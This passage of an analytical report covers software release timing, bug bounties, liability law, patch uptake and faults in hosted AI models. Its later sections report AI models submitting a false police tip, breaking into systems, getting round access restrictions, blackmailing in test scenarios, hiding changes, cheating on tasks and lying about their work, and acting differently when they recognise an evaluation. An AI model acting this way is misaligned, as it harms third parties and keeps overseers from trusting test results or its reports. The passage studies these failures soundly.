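Here T is the seller's own loss from a breach, W is what a criminal expects to make, and r is the value of recognition to an ethical hacker. The cost of searching is c_w for ethical hackers and c_b for criminals, and K is the probability that a severe fault remains at release. Each extra dollar of the seller's loss raises the bounty by 50 cents, and each extra dollar of recognition value lowers it by 50 cents. Longer testing reduces K, which lowers the bounty for a severe fault.

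In their basic model, a seller that can run a worthwhile bounty program always releases earlier than it would without one, because a fault left in the product is now more likely to lead to a bounty payment instead of a breach. In the release formula, this lowers w, which makes the release date earlier.

Gal-Or and colleagues attach several conditions to this. Criminals' expected gains, relative to the recognition ethical hackers can expect and adjusted for each side's search costs, must fall within a certain range. If the criminals' advantage is too large, the bounty needed to beat them becomes unattractive, and if it is too small, the seller has no reason to pay or the criminals have no chance anyway. Outside the basic model, delay must also be expensive, and the seller must be able to handle the reports it receives and turn them into safe patches without a long backlog. Slow patching weakens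 the case for earlier release and may eliminate it.

AI helps engineers draft patches faster, but it also makes it easy to send large numbers of worthless fault reports, which somebody has to check. If AI reduces the effort of finding faults more for criminals than for ethical hackers, the seller has to offer a larger bounty.

A seller can also limit the program to people it invites. Inviting more experts reduces each one's chance of winning, so each searches less. Gal-Or and colleagues find that the best number to invite is always smaller than the number of criminals. By their formula it is about half, for example five experts when there are ten criminals.

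Such a program raises the seller's profit whenever it is feasible, before counting the cost of running it. Users gain too if fewer criminals find faults first. But some of the seller's profit may come from secrecy. Without a program, an ethical hacker might publish the fault, which would embarrass the seller but let users protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature. The program's rules require the hacker to keep quiet until the repair is ready. Gal-Or and colleagues leave users' losses during that time out of their model, so we can't use it to judge whether the earlier release is good for users.

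### Making the seller pay for failures

Liability transfers losses from users to the seller, which raises w. The release formula implies that the seller should then test longer before release. In Kim's model, however, liability can lower quality.

When the seller compensates customers for attacks, customers no longer worry about security and will pay the full value of the software. The price becomes θ_min·V, and the seller pays L(q) to each customer. Reducing L by a dollar then saves the seller one dollar per customer, whereas without liability it would have raised the price by θ_min dollars. If θ_min is greater than 1, the seller has less reason to improve security than it would without liability.

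This example again uses customers with θ between 1.5 and 2.5. It assumes that losses fall steadily as quality improves, while the cost of quality grows with the square of quality. The table shows the quality that a monopolist selling to all of these customers would choose, for one set of costs.

| Who bears the losses | Security quality |
|---|---|
| Customers, who judge the risk correctly | 0.6 |
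| Customers, who expect half the true loss | 0.3 |
| The seller, paying L to every customer | 0.4 |
| The seller, paying each customer's whole loss | 0.8 |

Liability reduces quality from 0.6 to 0.4 when customers understand the risk, but raises it from 0.3 to 0.4 when they expect only half the true loss. Kim concludes that liability improves security when buyers underestimate the danger. The last row is an addition to Kim's analysis. A customer with a θ of 2 loses 2L in an attack but receives only L in the model. If the seller had to pay the whole loss, it would choose a quality of 0.8, which is also the best level for the seller and its customers together. So liability lowers quality here because the compensation is too small. Compensation could easily be too small in practice, since, as Kim acknowledges, losses from an attack are hard to estimate.

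Customers are better off under liability in Kim's model even when security gets worse, because they no longer bear the losses. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) argues that compensating victims and improving security are different goals that often call for different rules.

Sellers are unlikely to accept liability voluntarily. In a separate model, Kim finds that a monopolist that agrees with its customers about the risk has no reason to offer to share their losses. A newcomer with a product of the same quality might make such an offer to avoid competing on price alone. A government can get the monopolist to improve quality by requiring it to bear a certain share of the losses. Subsidizing customers' spending on security has the opposite effect, because it gives the seller less reason to improve the product.

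Patches complicate liability because customers can prevent some losses by installing them, but this takes time and money. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compare three policies: making the seller pay for customers' losses, making it pay their patching costs, and having the government set a standard for investment in security. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a shorter account of the same comparison, defines liability for losses as full or partial compensation after a zero-day attack, in which attackers use a fault before the seller can release a patch. The best policy depends on how common such attacks are.

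| Policy | Zero-day attacks rare | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Seller pays for losses | Can increase investment and benefit society | Ineffective |
| Seller pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Worse than paying part of patching costs, unless patching is expensive |

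These results assume that the seller has time to make its software more secure. In the short run, when the software is already on the market and its security can't change, August and Tunca find that making the seller pay for losses doesn't benefit society.

Making the seller pay for patching can also improve the timing of patches. Sellers often release patches on one schedule while the firms that use the software install them on another. *Security Patch Management* shows that sharing the cost of patching can bring the schedules together and achieve the best result for society. Liability alone can't do this unless the schedules already match. In the release formula, paying for installation raises the seller's cost for every patch, so the seller has more reason to find faults before release.

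### What European law requires

European law now combines several of these remedies. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets security standards for software and connected devices. From December 11, 2027, when its main duties take effect, manufacturers will have to handle security faults and keep testing the product's security for at least five years after sale, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They will generally have to provide security updates free. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report faults that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

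The Act mainly affects S, the date when testing stops. In the worked example, the most expensive plan was to release early and then move the testers to another project. A manufacturer will no longer be able to do that with security testing, and the support period also covers some of the years that August and Niculescu's seller ignores. The Act limits the release date R as well, because a manufacturer may not sell a product with a security fault that it knows attackers could exploit. It can still ship faults it hasn't found, and known faults that don't affect security. The Act mostly doesn't cover services that people use only over a network, so it affects hosted models much less than installed software.

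The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes w. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over a network. Free open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, even if they didn't buy the product. Some of the outsiders' losses in the first table would therefore become the seller's.

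Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still patch a product therefore stays responsible for it for longer.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property and data used only for work, or purely financial losses. The hospital in the opening example could not use the directive to recover the cost of its website going down. So much of what software failures cost other people will remain outside w unless a contract or another law brings it in.

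The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines depend on whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, so they don't rise with each field failure as compensation does. The power to restrict a model affects the delay cost instead, because an order to withdraw it could take away the sales and market position that the developer sought by releasing early.

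## Checking whether patches reach users in time and work

The release formula assumes that a fault testers find after release never affects a customer. This holds only if the patch is installed on the customer's machine before the fault would have caused a failure, and if the patch doesn't break anything else.

### Why users put off patches

*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites studies estimating that patching costs a firm around $1,000 per server, because administrators have to try the patch on test machines, roll it out and test again. Patching is less of a burden for people at home, but they have to stop what they are doing and restart the computer.

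In the model that August and colleagues use, a user who leaves a copy unpatched can expect to lose

b · (D·u + I)

Here b is what the software is worth to that user, and u is the share of people running unpatched copies. D is the risk from attacks that get worse as u rises, such as a program that spreads from one unpatched machine to the next. I is the risk from attacks that don't depend on u, such as one aimed at a particular company. Users install the patch themselves only if this loss is greater than the cost of installing it.

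Suppose the software is worth $10,000 to a firm, D is 0.2 and I is 0.02 (invented figures). If half of all users are unpatched, the firm expects to lose $1,200, so it will pay $1,000 to patch. If other users patch and the unpatched share, u, falls to 0.3, the firm's expected loss is $800, which is less than the cost of patching, so it stops. Its unpatched server then adds to everyone else's risk. Similarly, people have less reason to get a vaccine once most others have had it.

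Failing to install a patch in time can lead to very large losses. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows fault on March 14, 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that fault to hit more than 200,000 computers that still lacked the patch, in over 150 countries. The NotPetya attack spread through the same fault a month after that. It stopped work at 76 port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk, which lost $200 million to $300 million.

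August and colleagues suggest that sellers charge buyers for the right to choose when to install patches, and give a discount to those who let the seller install them automatically. In their model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched copies and raises the seller's profit. Society doesn't always gain, because when automatic updates are little burden to users, the seller may set prices that lead fewer people to use the software. The case for this pricing is stronger where few people update automatically today.

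Some users have good reason to refuse automatic updates. QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $14 million because its transfer process didn't work with an update it had not tested well enough.

Installation is still slow. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch faults that attackers are known to be using, which administrators should patch first. In the worked example, a delay of seven periods was enough for customers to encounter as many faults as they would have without patches. If a period is a week, 87 days is more than twelve periods.

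### The worked example with half the copies updated

Roy and Bagchi don't consider partial uptake, so what follows is the author's own calculation, which extends their formula. Let a be the share of copies that get each patch before the fault would have caused a failure, and assume that the rest never get it. A fault that testers find after release then costs the seller (1 − a)·w, where before it cost nothing. The total becomes

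Cost = v·S + w·n(R) − a·w·[λ/(λ+ρ)]·[n(R) − n(S)] + g(R)

The second term charges w for every fault in the product at release, and the third subtracts what the seller saves on those the testers find first. If a is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. The conditions for the cheapest plan are

n(S) = v/(aλw)

g′(R) = w·λ·n(R)·[1 − aλ/(λ+ρ)] − v·ρ/(λ+ρ)

If half the copies are updated, the seller should stop testing when 50 faults remain instead of 25. The release condition becomes 14R = 1.286·n(R) − 14.3, which holds at R = 16.5.

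| Share of copies updated | Release date | Faults at release | Testing stops | Total cost | Saving from patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 311 | 29.7 | 4,573 | 29% |
| 90% | 13.0 | 274 | 29.3 | 4,952 | 23% |
| 75% | 14.5 | 234 | 28.4 | 5,429 | 16% |
| 50% | 16.5 | 191 | 26.1 | 6,038 | 7% |
| 25% | 18.1 | 163 | 21.6 | 6,420 | 1% |
| None | 18.6 | 155 | 18.6 | 6,465 | – |

The saving from patching falls faster than uptake does. If half the copies are updated, the seller saves less than a quarter of what it would save if all of them were. Below about 16 percent uptake, testing after release isn't worth its cost, and the seller should choose the same release date as a seller that can't patch.

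A seller that overestimates uptake can do worse than that. If it releases at period 11.7 and keeps testing until period 29.7 because it expects every copy to be updated, but only half are, its total cost is about 6,620. Testing until period 18.6 and never issuing a patch would have cost less.

These figures are still kind to patches, because they include w only once per fault. For a hosted service, a is 1.

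### Attackers can learn from a patch

A security patch protects the users who install it but puts everyone else in more danger than before, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the patch, see which lines the seller changed, and work back to the fault. Most faults, by contrast, cause failures by accident, at a rate that doesn't change when the seller publishes a repair.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models patching as a race between defender and attacker. The defender has to find the fault, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working attack, and can get one by finding the fault independently or by studying the patch. The damage in each round is proportional to the share of copies still unpatched, and that share falls by a fixed amount per round.

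The damage done after a patch is released depends on how quickly attackers work, as well as on how quickly users install it. Suppose users patch a tenth of all copies each day. An attacker who needs a week to build the attack finds 30 percent of copies still unpatched on the first day of the attack, 20 percent on the second and 10 percent on the third. Together, that equals 0.6 of a day's damage with every copy unpatched. An attacker who is ready on the day the patch comes out does 5.5 days' worth, about nine times as much, even though users install the patch at the same rate.

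### Deadlines for disclosure

People who find a security fault in someone else's product usually tell the seller privately and set a date for publishing it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) asked how long the seller should get. In their model, a public body sets the deadline and the seller then decides when to release its patch. Without a deadline, the seller takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the losses if criminals find the fault before the patch is out. A deadline gives the seller a reason to hurry, because publishing an unpatched fault would make attacks more likely and cost the seller more.

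Publishing a fault at once would leave users exposed with no patch to install, and keeping it secret indefinitely would remove the pressure on the seller to fix it. The best deadline is therefore in between. Landolt and colleagues note that the industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

There is good evidence that disclosure speeds up patches. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a vendor that had not yet patched a fault was nearly two and a half times as likely to patch it at any given moment once the fault was public. It is less clear whether disclosure makes software better. An earlier analysis by Eric Rescorla, which Landolt and colleagues also discuss, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing faults improves quality much.

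A 90-day deadline makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the fault independently before the patch is out, and if most users can install the patch before attackers turn it into an attack. AI has made both conditions less likely to hold.

### How AI has shortened the race

Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

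*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign in late August 2026 in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents exploited two faults that had been public for four days, and went from an empty workspace to the first break-in at a real victim in less than four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The model was a cheap one with open weights, so restricting access to the best hosted models would not have stopped this attack.

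Organizations that patched within three days of disclosure would have been safe from this campaign, but those that patched weekly might not have been. The median of 87 days is far too long.

Attackers may not need the patch to find the fault it repairs. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a fault was about and used his own AI agents to find it before the patch was public. Open-source projects often agree to keep a fault secret while they prepare a repair, but dozens of people may have to know about it. If one careless hint is enough to find the fault, this secrecy protects users much less than it used to.

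AI also helps defenders find and repair faults, so it doesn't have to favor attackers overall. But in Landolt and colleagues' model, giving both sides a new AI system at the same time doesn't help defenders, because they still have more steps to complete than attackers. Giving it to defenders first does help them.

### The PHP emergency

About 70 percent of websites depend on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers had to repair two faults that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. News of the faults leaked before the repairs were ready.

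The PHP project reserved reference numbers for the two faults on October 12, according to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that Amazon later found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoy servers on October 17. The PHP team released its fixes on October 21, four days after that attempt.

While they waited, administrators shared stopgaps, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected some of them. One was to switch off a common way of uploading files. This may have protected some sites for a few hours, but attackers could also guess from it which part of the code to examine. One of PHP's core developers said only the patch would work. Some operators took their websites offline.

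Many operators couldn't install the patches as soon as they came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package, and how to tell whether it had installed. The PHP team issued patches for four recent version lines, but many servers run older ones. Their owners had to get a patch from another supplier or move to a newer version of PHP, and moving can break a website that relies on the old version.

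The damage in the first week was smaller than many people had feared. By October 28 GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, and only two had succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable test machines. The first success came almost seven days after the patch. Ezra and Zhang report that the first working attacks on Amazon's decoys came earlier, within three days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reached a conclusion broadly consistent with GreyNoise's counts.

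However, Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries, and got into a network connected to the US government. Counts of failed attempts against decoys are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do to a chosen target.

The leak removed most of the head start that secrecy was supposed to provide, but attackers still needed some time to build a reliable attack. A site that updated within a day or two was probably safe from most attackers, but waiting for the next monthly maintenance window was much riskier.

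### Too many faults to repair

AI models have also made finding faults much easier than dealing with them. By November 13, 2026, over 100,000 security faults had been made public that year, more than double the 2025 total, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). This figure shows how much work has reached the people who write patches and the people who install them, though not how many faults remain unrepaired, because many already have patches.

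Maintainers can spend longer checking a vulnerability report than fixing the fault. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once he and his colleagues have confirmed the fault. Early AI-written reports were often entirely made up. Newer ones are mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether the fault is a security problem, and they take longer to check because they are better. They rarely include a fix.

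TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes Linux kernel maintainers as barely able to keep up. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle to release fixes faster, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

The people who install patches then have to deal with everyone's fixes at once. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security faults, up from about 170 a year earlier. A team that could once spend a working day testing each fix would now have about an hour. Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch faults found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

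This may be temporary, because a given tool can find only a limited number of faults in a product. The rate should fall as developers repair them, as it does in the release formula. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said he saw signs of a peak, while Anthropic's deputy security chief predicted that the worst was still to come. Both could be right, because the Linux kernel has had far more attention than most of the software that runs factories or water systems, and each stronger model raises λ again.

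### Patches that break things

*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) studied urgent patches to Firefox. At the time, new code normally spent six weeks in each of three test versions before it reached the public. Developers could ask to move an important patch ahead, but it then lost six weeks of testing for every version it skipped. They made 7,267 such requests between September 2014 and August 2016. New faults came from 8.8 percent of the patches moved ahead into the second test version, 8.3 percent of those moved into the third, and 7.9 percent of those moved into the public release.

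These rates are lower than the 12.2 percent that Su and colleagues found for all Firefox changes, but they don't show that rushing is harmless. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, and Mozilla's release managers turned down patches that looked risky, applying the strictest standard to the public release. The managers were surprised at how often fixes for crashes and security faults caused new problems, and suspected that urgency had lowered the quality of those fixes.

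The clearest difference between patches that caused faults and clean ones was size. In the public release, the median patch that caused a fault changed 108 lines, while the median clean one changed 27. The test versions showed the same pattern.

A fault in a patch can be much more disruptive on a customer's network, where many systems depend on each other. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency. Stanciuc repeats a report, based on three people familiar with private talks, that bank executives and the agency blamed rushed repairs of faults that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the outages at the agency and the banks to badly installed patches. There is less evidence that patches caused the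 other outages. Most of the organizations blamed system upgrades without giving details, and the US government said the outages were unconnected.

One security specialist told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can use the known faults in the meantime. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse.

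### The CrowdStrike outage

The most damaging faulty update so far came from CrowdStrike, a security company. Its program watches for attacks and runs deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection rules, which its own checking software had passed. One of the rules made the program look for a twenty-first input value when it had received only twenty, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

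The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so administrators had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

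This update did well by the measures used so far, because it reached millions of machines within minutes, ahead of the attacks it was meant to detect. But that speed made the outage worse, because nobody had time to notice the first crashes and prevent the rest. Some cautious customers had set the program to stay one or two versions behind, but that setting didn't apply to rule files. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over these files and now sends them to a few machines first.

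Lowering λ a little to allow for faulty repairs doesn't account for an update that disables every copy. Such an update costs many times w and can also leave the seller unable to send another.

### When to install

Anyone who receives a patch has to weigh the risk of being attacked without it against the risk that it will break something. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) compared these risks using data on real patches and found that ten and thirty days after release were good times to install. By then, other users had run into many of the bad patches, and the sellers had withdrawn or corrected them.

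An invented example shows why that advice no longer holds for the most dangerous faults. Suppose a patch has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that would cost a firm $200,000, so the expected loss is $4,000. Each day of testing halves the remaining risk, so the first day saves $2,000, the second $1,000 and the third $500. A successful attack would cost the firm $1 million.

| Chance of a successful attack per day | Cost of each day's wait | Best time to install |
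|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | After five days of testing |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | After one or two days |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | At once |

If AI raises the daily chance of an attack from the first row to the last, the firm should install the patch without testing it and accept the full $4,000 risk of an outage. Each patch then costs its users more, and the release formula leaves out that cost.

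A firm also shouldn't apply the last row to all 1,400 repairs in a monthly update. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how quickly faults are discovered and how quickly attackers use them, but some faults still attract attackers more than others. A fault in a server that anyone on the internet can reach may need a repair within hours, while a repair for an isolated machine can wait until it has been properly tested.

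Sellers can make this choice easier by keeping urgent patches small and separate. If a seller bundles an urgent repair with dozens of others, a firm that needs the urgent one today also has to accept the risk of the others.

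## Deciding whether a fault in a hosted AI model can be fixed by an update

The developer of a hosted model installs every update itself, so users avoid most of the work that held up the PHP patches. This strengthens the case for early release, but only by speeding up installation. The developer first has to find the fault and work out a repair, and the fault keeps causing failures until a repaired version replaces the faulty one.

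The first step, noticing the fault, can matter a great deal. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000 and the model handles 10 million conversations a day. The fault then causes 100 failures a day. If the developer notices after two days and takes another day to restore an earlier version, there are 300 failures. If noticing takes 72 days, as it did for Anthropic in a case described below, there are 7,300. Restoring the earlier version in an hour instead of a day would prevent fewer than 100 of those.

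### Faults that users don't report

Users complain quickly when a model refuses a reasonable request or returns a table their software can't read. They are much less likely to report a wrong answer that looks right, since people often ask a model because they don't know the answer. When a program calls the model and passes the result to another program, there may be nobody reading it.

Users may even like a fault. Someone who shows a model a bad business plan and hears that it is brilliant has no reason to complain. And when a model affects someone who isn't using it, that person may not know a model was involved.

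The release formula uses one number, ρ, for the rate at which users run into faults, and assumes that the seller hears about each fault as soon as a user runs into it. But for a flattering answer or a plausible mistake, the rate at which users run into the fault differs from the rate at which the seller hears about it. Having more users then produces more failures without helping the seller find the fault.

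### Two months to find a false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a police site that collects tips, and the model filled in the form as if it might have information.

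Anthropic found out on September 28 that one of its AI models had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had seen it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

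The tip came from one of Anthropic's own tests, so it wasn't a field failure in the sense used here. That makes the delay more worrying, because Anthropic was running the model itself and didn't need a customer to report anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes related cases where Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

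Even a deliberate search can miss an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which was discovered only in August because the first search had overlooked a set of records. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

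Developers also use one AI system to monitor another while it works, by checking its actions and written reasoning. This could help them detect faults sooner, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The paper is from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models before release.

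### Models that recognize a test

If users won't find a fault, testers have to find it before release, and their results are reliable only if the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), 凤凰网's news report on the institute's findings.

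A model sometimes behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the first line of the task stated that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, these numbers come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

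Anthropic looks for the same effect by examining a model's internal activity during its audits. A model acting as judge flagged 43 percent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2 as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

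*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave slightly worse in real use than in tests.

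Sometimes the developer doesn't trust its own test results. Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, because the model had so often shown that it recognized the tests (safety report quoted in Willison, 2025). These tests involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. They probably wouldn't have predicted a false tip anyway, since their situations were much more extreme.

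This weakens the rule of stopping testing once testers find few enough faults per period. With a model that recognizes tests, the count could fall because the model has become better at recognizing them, even if as many faults remain.

### The kinds of repair

This table lists ways a developer can respond to a known fault. The speeds are rough, except those from the GPT-4o episode described below.

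| Change | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions to the model | Hours | Products that use the developer's instructions | Can alter other answers; the model may not always follow them |
| Input or output filter | Hours to weeks | All use that passes through the filter | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Further training | Weeks or more | Users of the new version | Can break things that worked |
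| Rollback | About a day | Users of the faulty version | Loses the update's improvements and brings back older faults |
| Withdrawal | As soon as the developer decides | Everyone using the model | Users lose everything the model did well |

The developer's instructions, known as a system prompt, are text that the model receives at the start of a conversation. The developer can change them quickly, but businesses that build products on a model usually write their own. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the format of a model's answers and break the software that reads them.

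A filter checks what goes into the model or what comes out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter doesn't change the model, so the model can still attempt anything the filter fails to recognize.

Filters also stop some legitimate work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters for subjects such as biology and computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Fable's filters will still block some harmless requests. They do so less often than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5.

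Further training is the only way to change the model's own behavior without going back to an older version. Fortune reports that after the false tip, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior." A company repairing ordinary software would normally promise to remove the fault.

### A learned behavior has no faulty line

The Linux kernel repair was incomplete because of one faulty check, which a programmer could find and correct. A model computes its answers from billions of weights, and the same weights contribute to answers on many subjects. Researchers can trace some behaviors to particular parts of a model, but not well enough to correct most faults by editing the weights directly.

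Developers change the behavior indirectly instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then gives the model questions, scores the answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several measures, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

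A repair made this way can miss variants of the fault, because the training examples cover only some of the situations in which it occurs. A model that learns not to praise bad business plans may still praise bad poems. The repair can also affect unrelated answers, because it changes weights that the model uses for those answers too.

It is also harder to tell whether the repair worked. A model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, so training usually makes a failure rarer without ruling it out. If a fault still appears in one answer in 1,000, a developer that tests 500 answers has a 61 percent chance of seeing no failures. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 answers without a failure, to questions that resemble those users ask.

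### How well repairs carry over

Few published experiments measure this directly. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail or corporate espionage in invented scenarios, and it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other misbehavior, such as altering records, hiding a change to a program and coaching a person acting on the model's behalf. Because these tests are different, they don't show that the blackmail repair failed, only that a good result on the original tests isn't enough to establish that the whole family of behaviors is fixed.

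peralice's experiment gives a more direct comparison. On a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, and almost never on most tasks. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 percent of the time. At first this looked like a successful repair. But in some of the remaining cases, Fable 5.2 had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its program. It also exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming task outside the benchmark. Overall, peralice's impression was that it lied, exaggerated and took advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The main improvement was on tasks that were easy to recognize as traps.

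### What model updates break

Researchers call it a *regression* when a new version gets something wrong that the old one got right. An update can cause many regressions even if the new version is better on average.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It compared each judgment with a human's and counted a regression whenever the old version agreed with the human and the new one didn't. With one set of instructions, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older version's correct judgments, and going back lost 21.8 percent of the newer version's.

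These two figures imply that for every 100 judgments Llama 3 got right, Llama 3.1 got about 7 of them wrong and got right about 26 others that Llama 3 had missed. Most users would welcome that exchange, but a business that depended on the 7 would not. If the developer found a serious fault in the new version after customers had come to rely on the 26 improvements, restoring the old version would take those improvements away.

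The number of regressions also depends on the instructions given to the model. In the same study, a second set of instructions produced many more regressions for nearly all the model families. Customers therefore can't rely on the developer's figures to predict how an update will affect their own products.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that could tell developers in advance which answers an update was likely to make worse. It covered five updates within model families, using six benchmarks, and found no sign that worked on every kind of task. The new version's confidence in its answer was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to an answer worked better. The study suggests sending doubtful questions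 back to the old version, which is possible only while the developer keeps it running.

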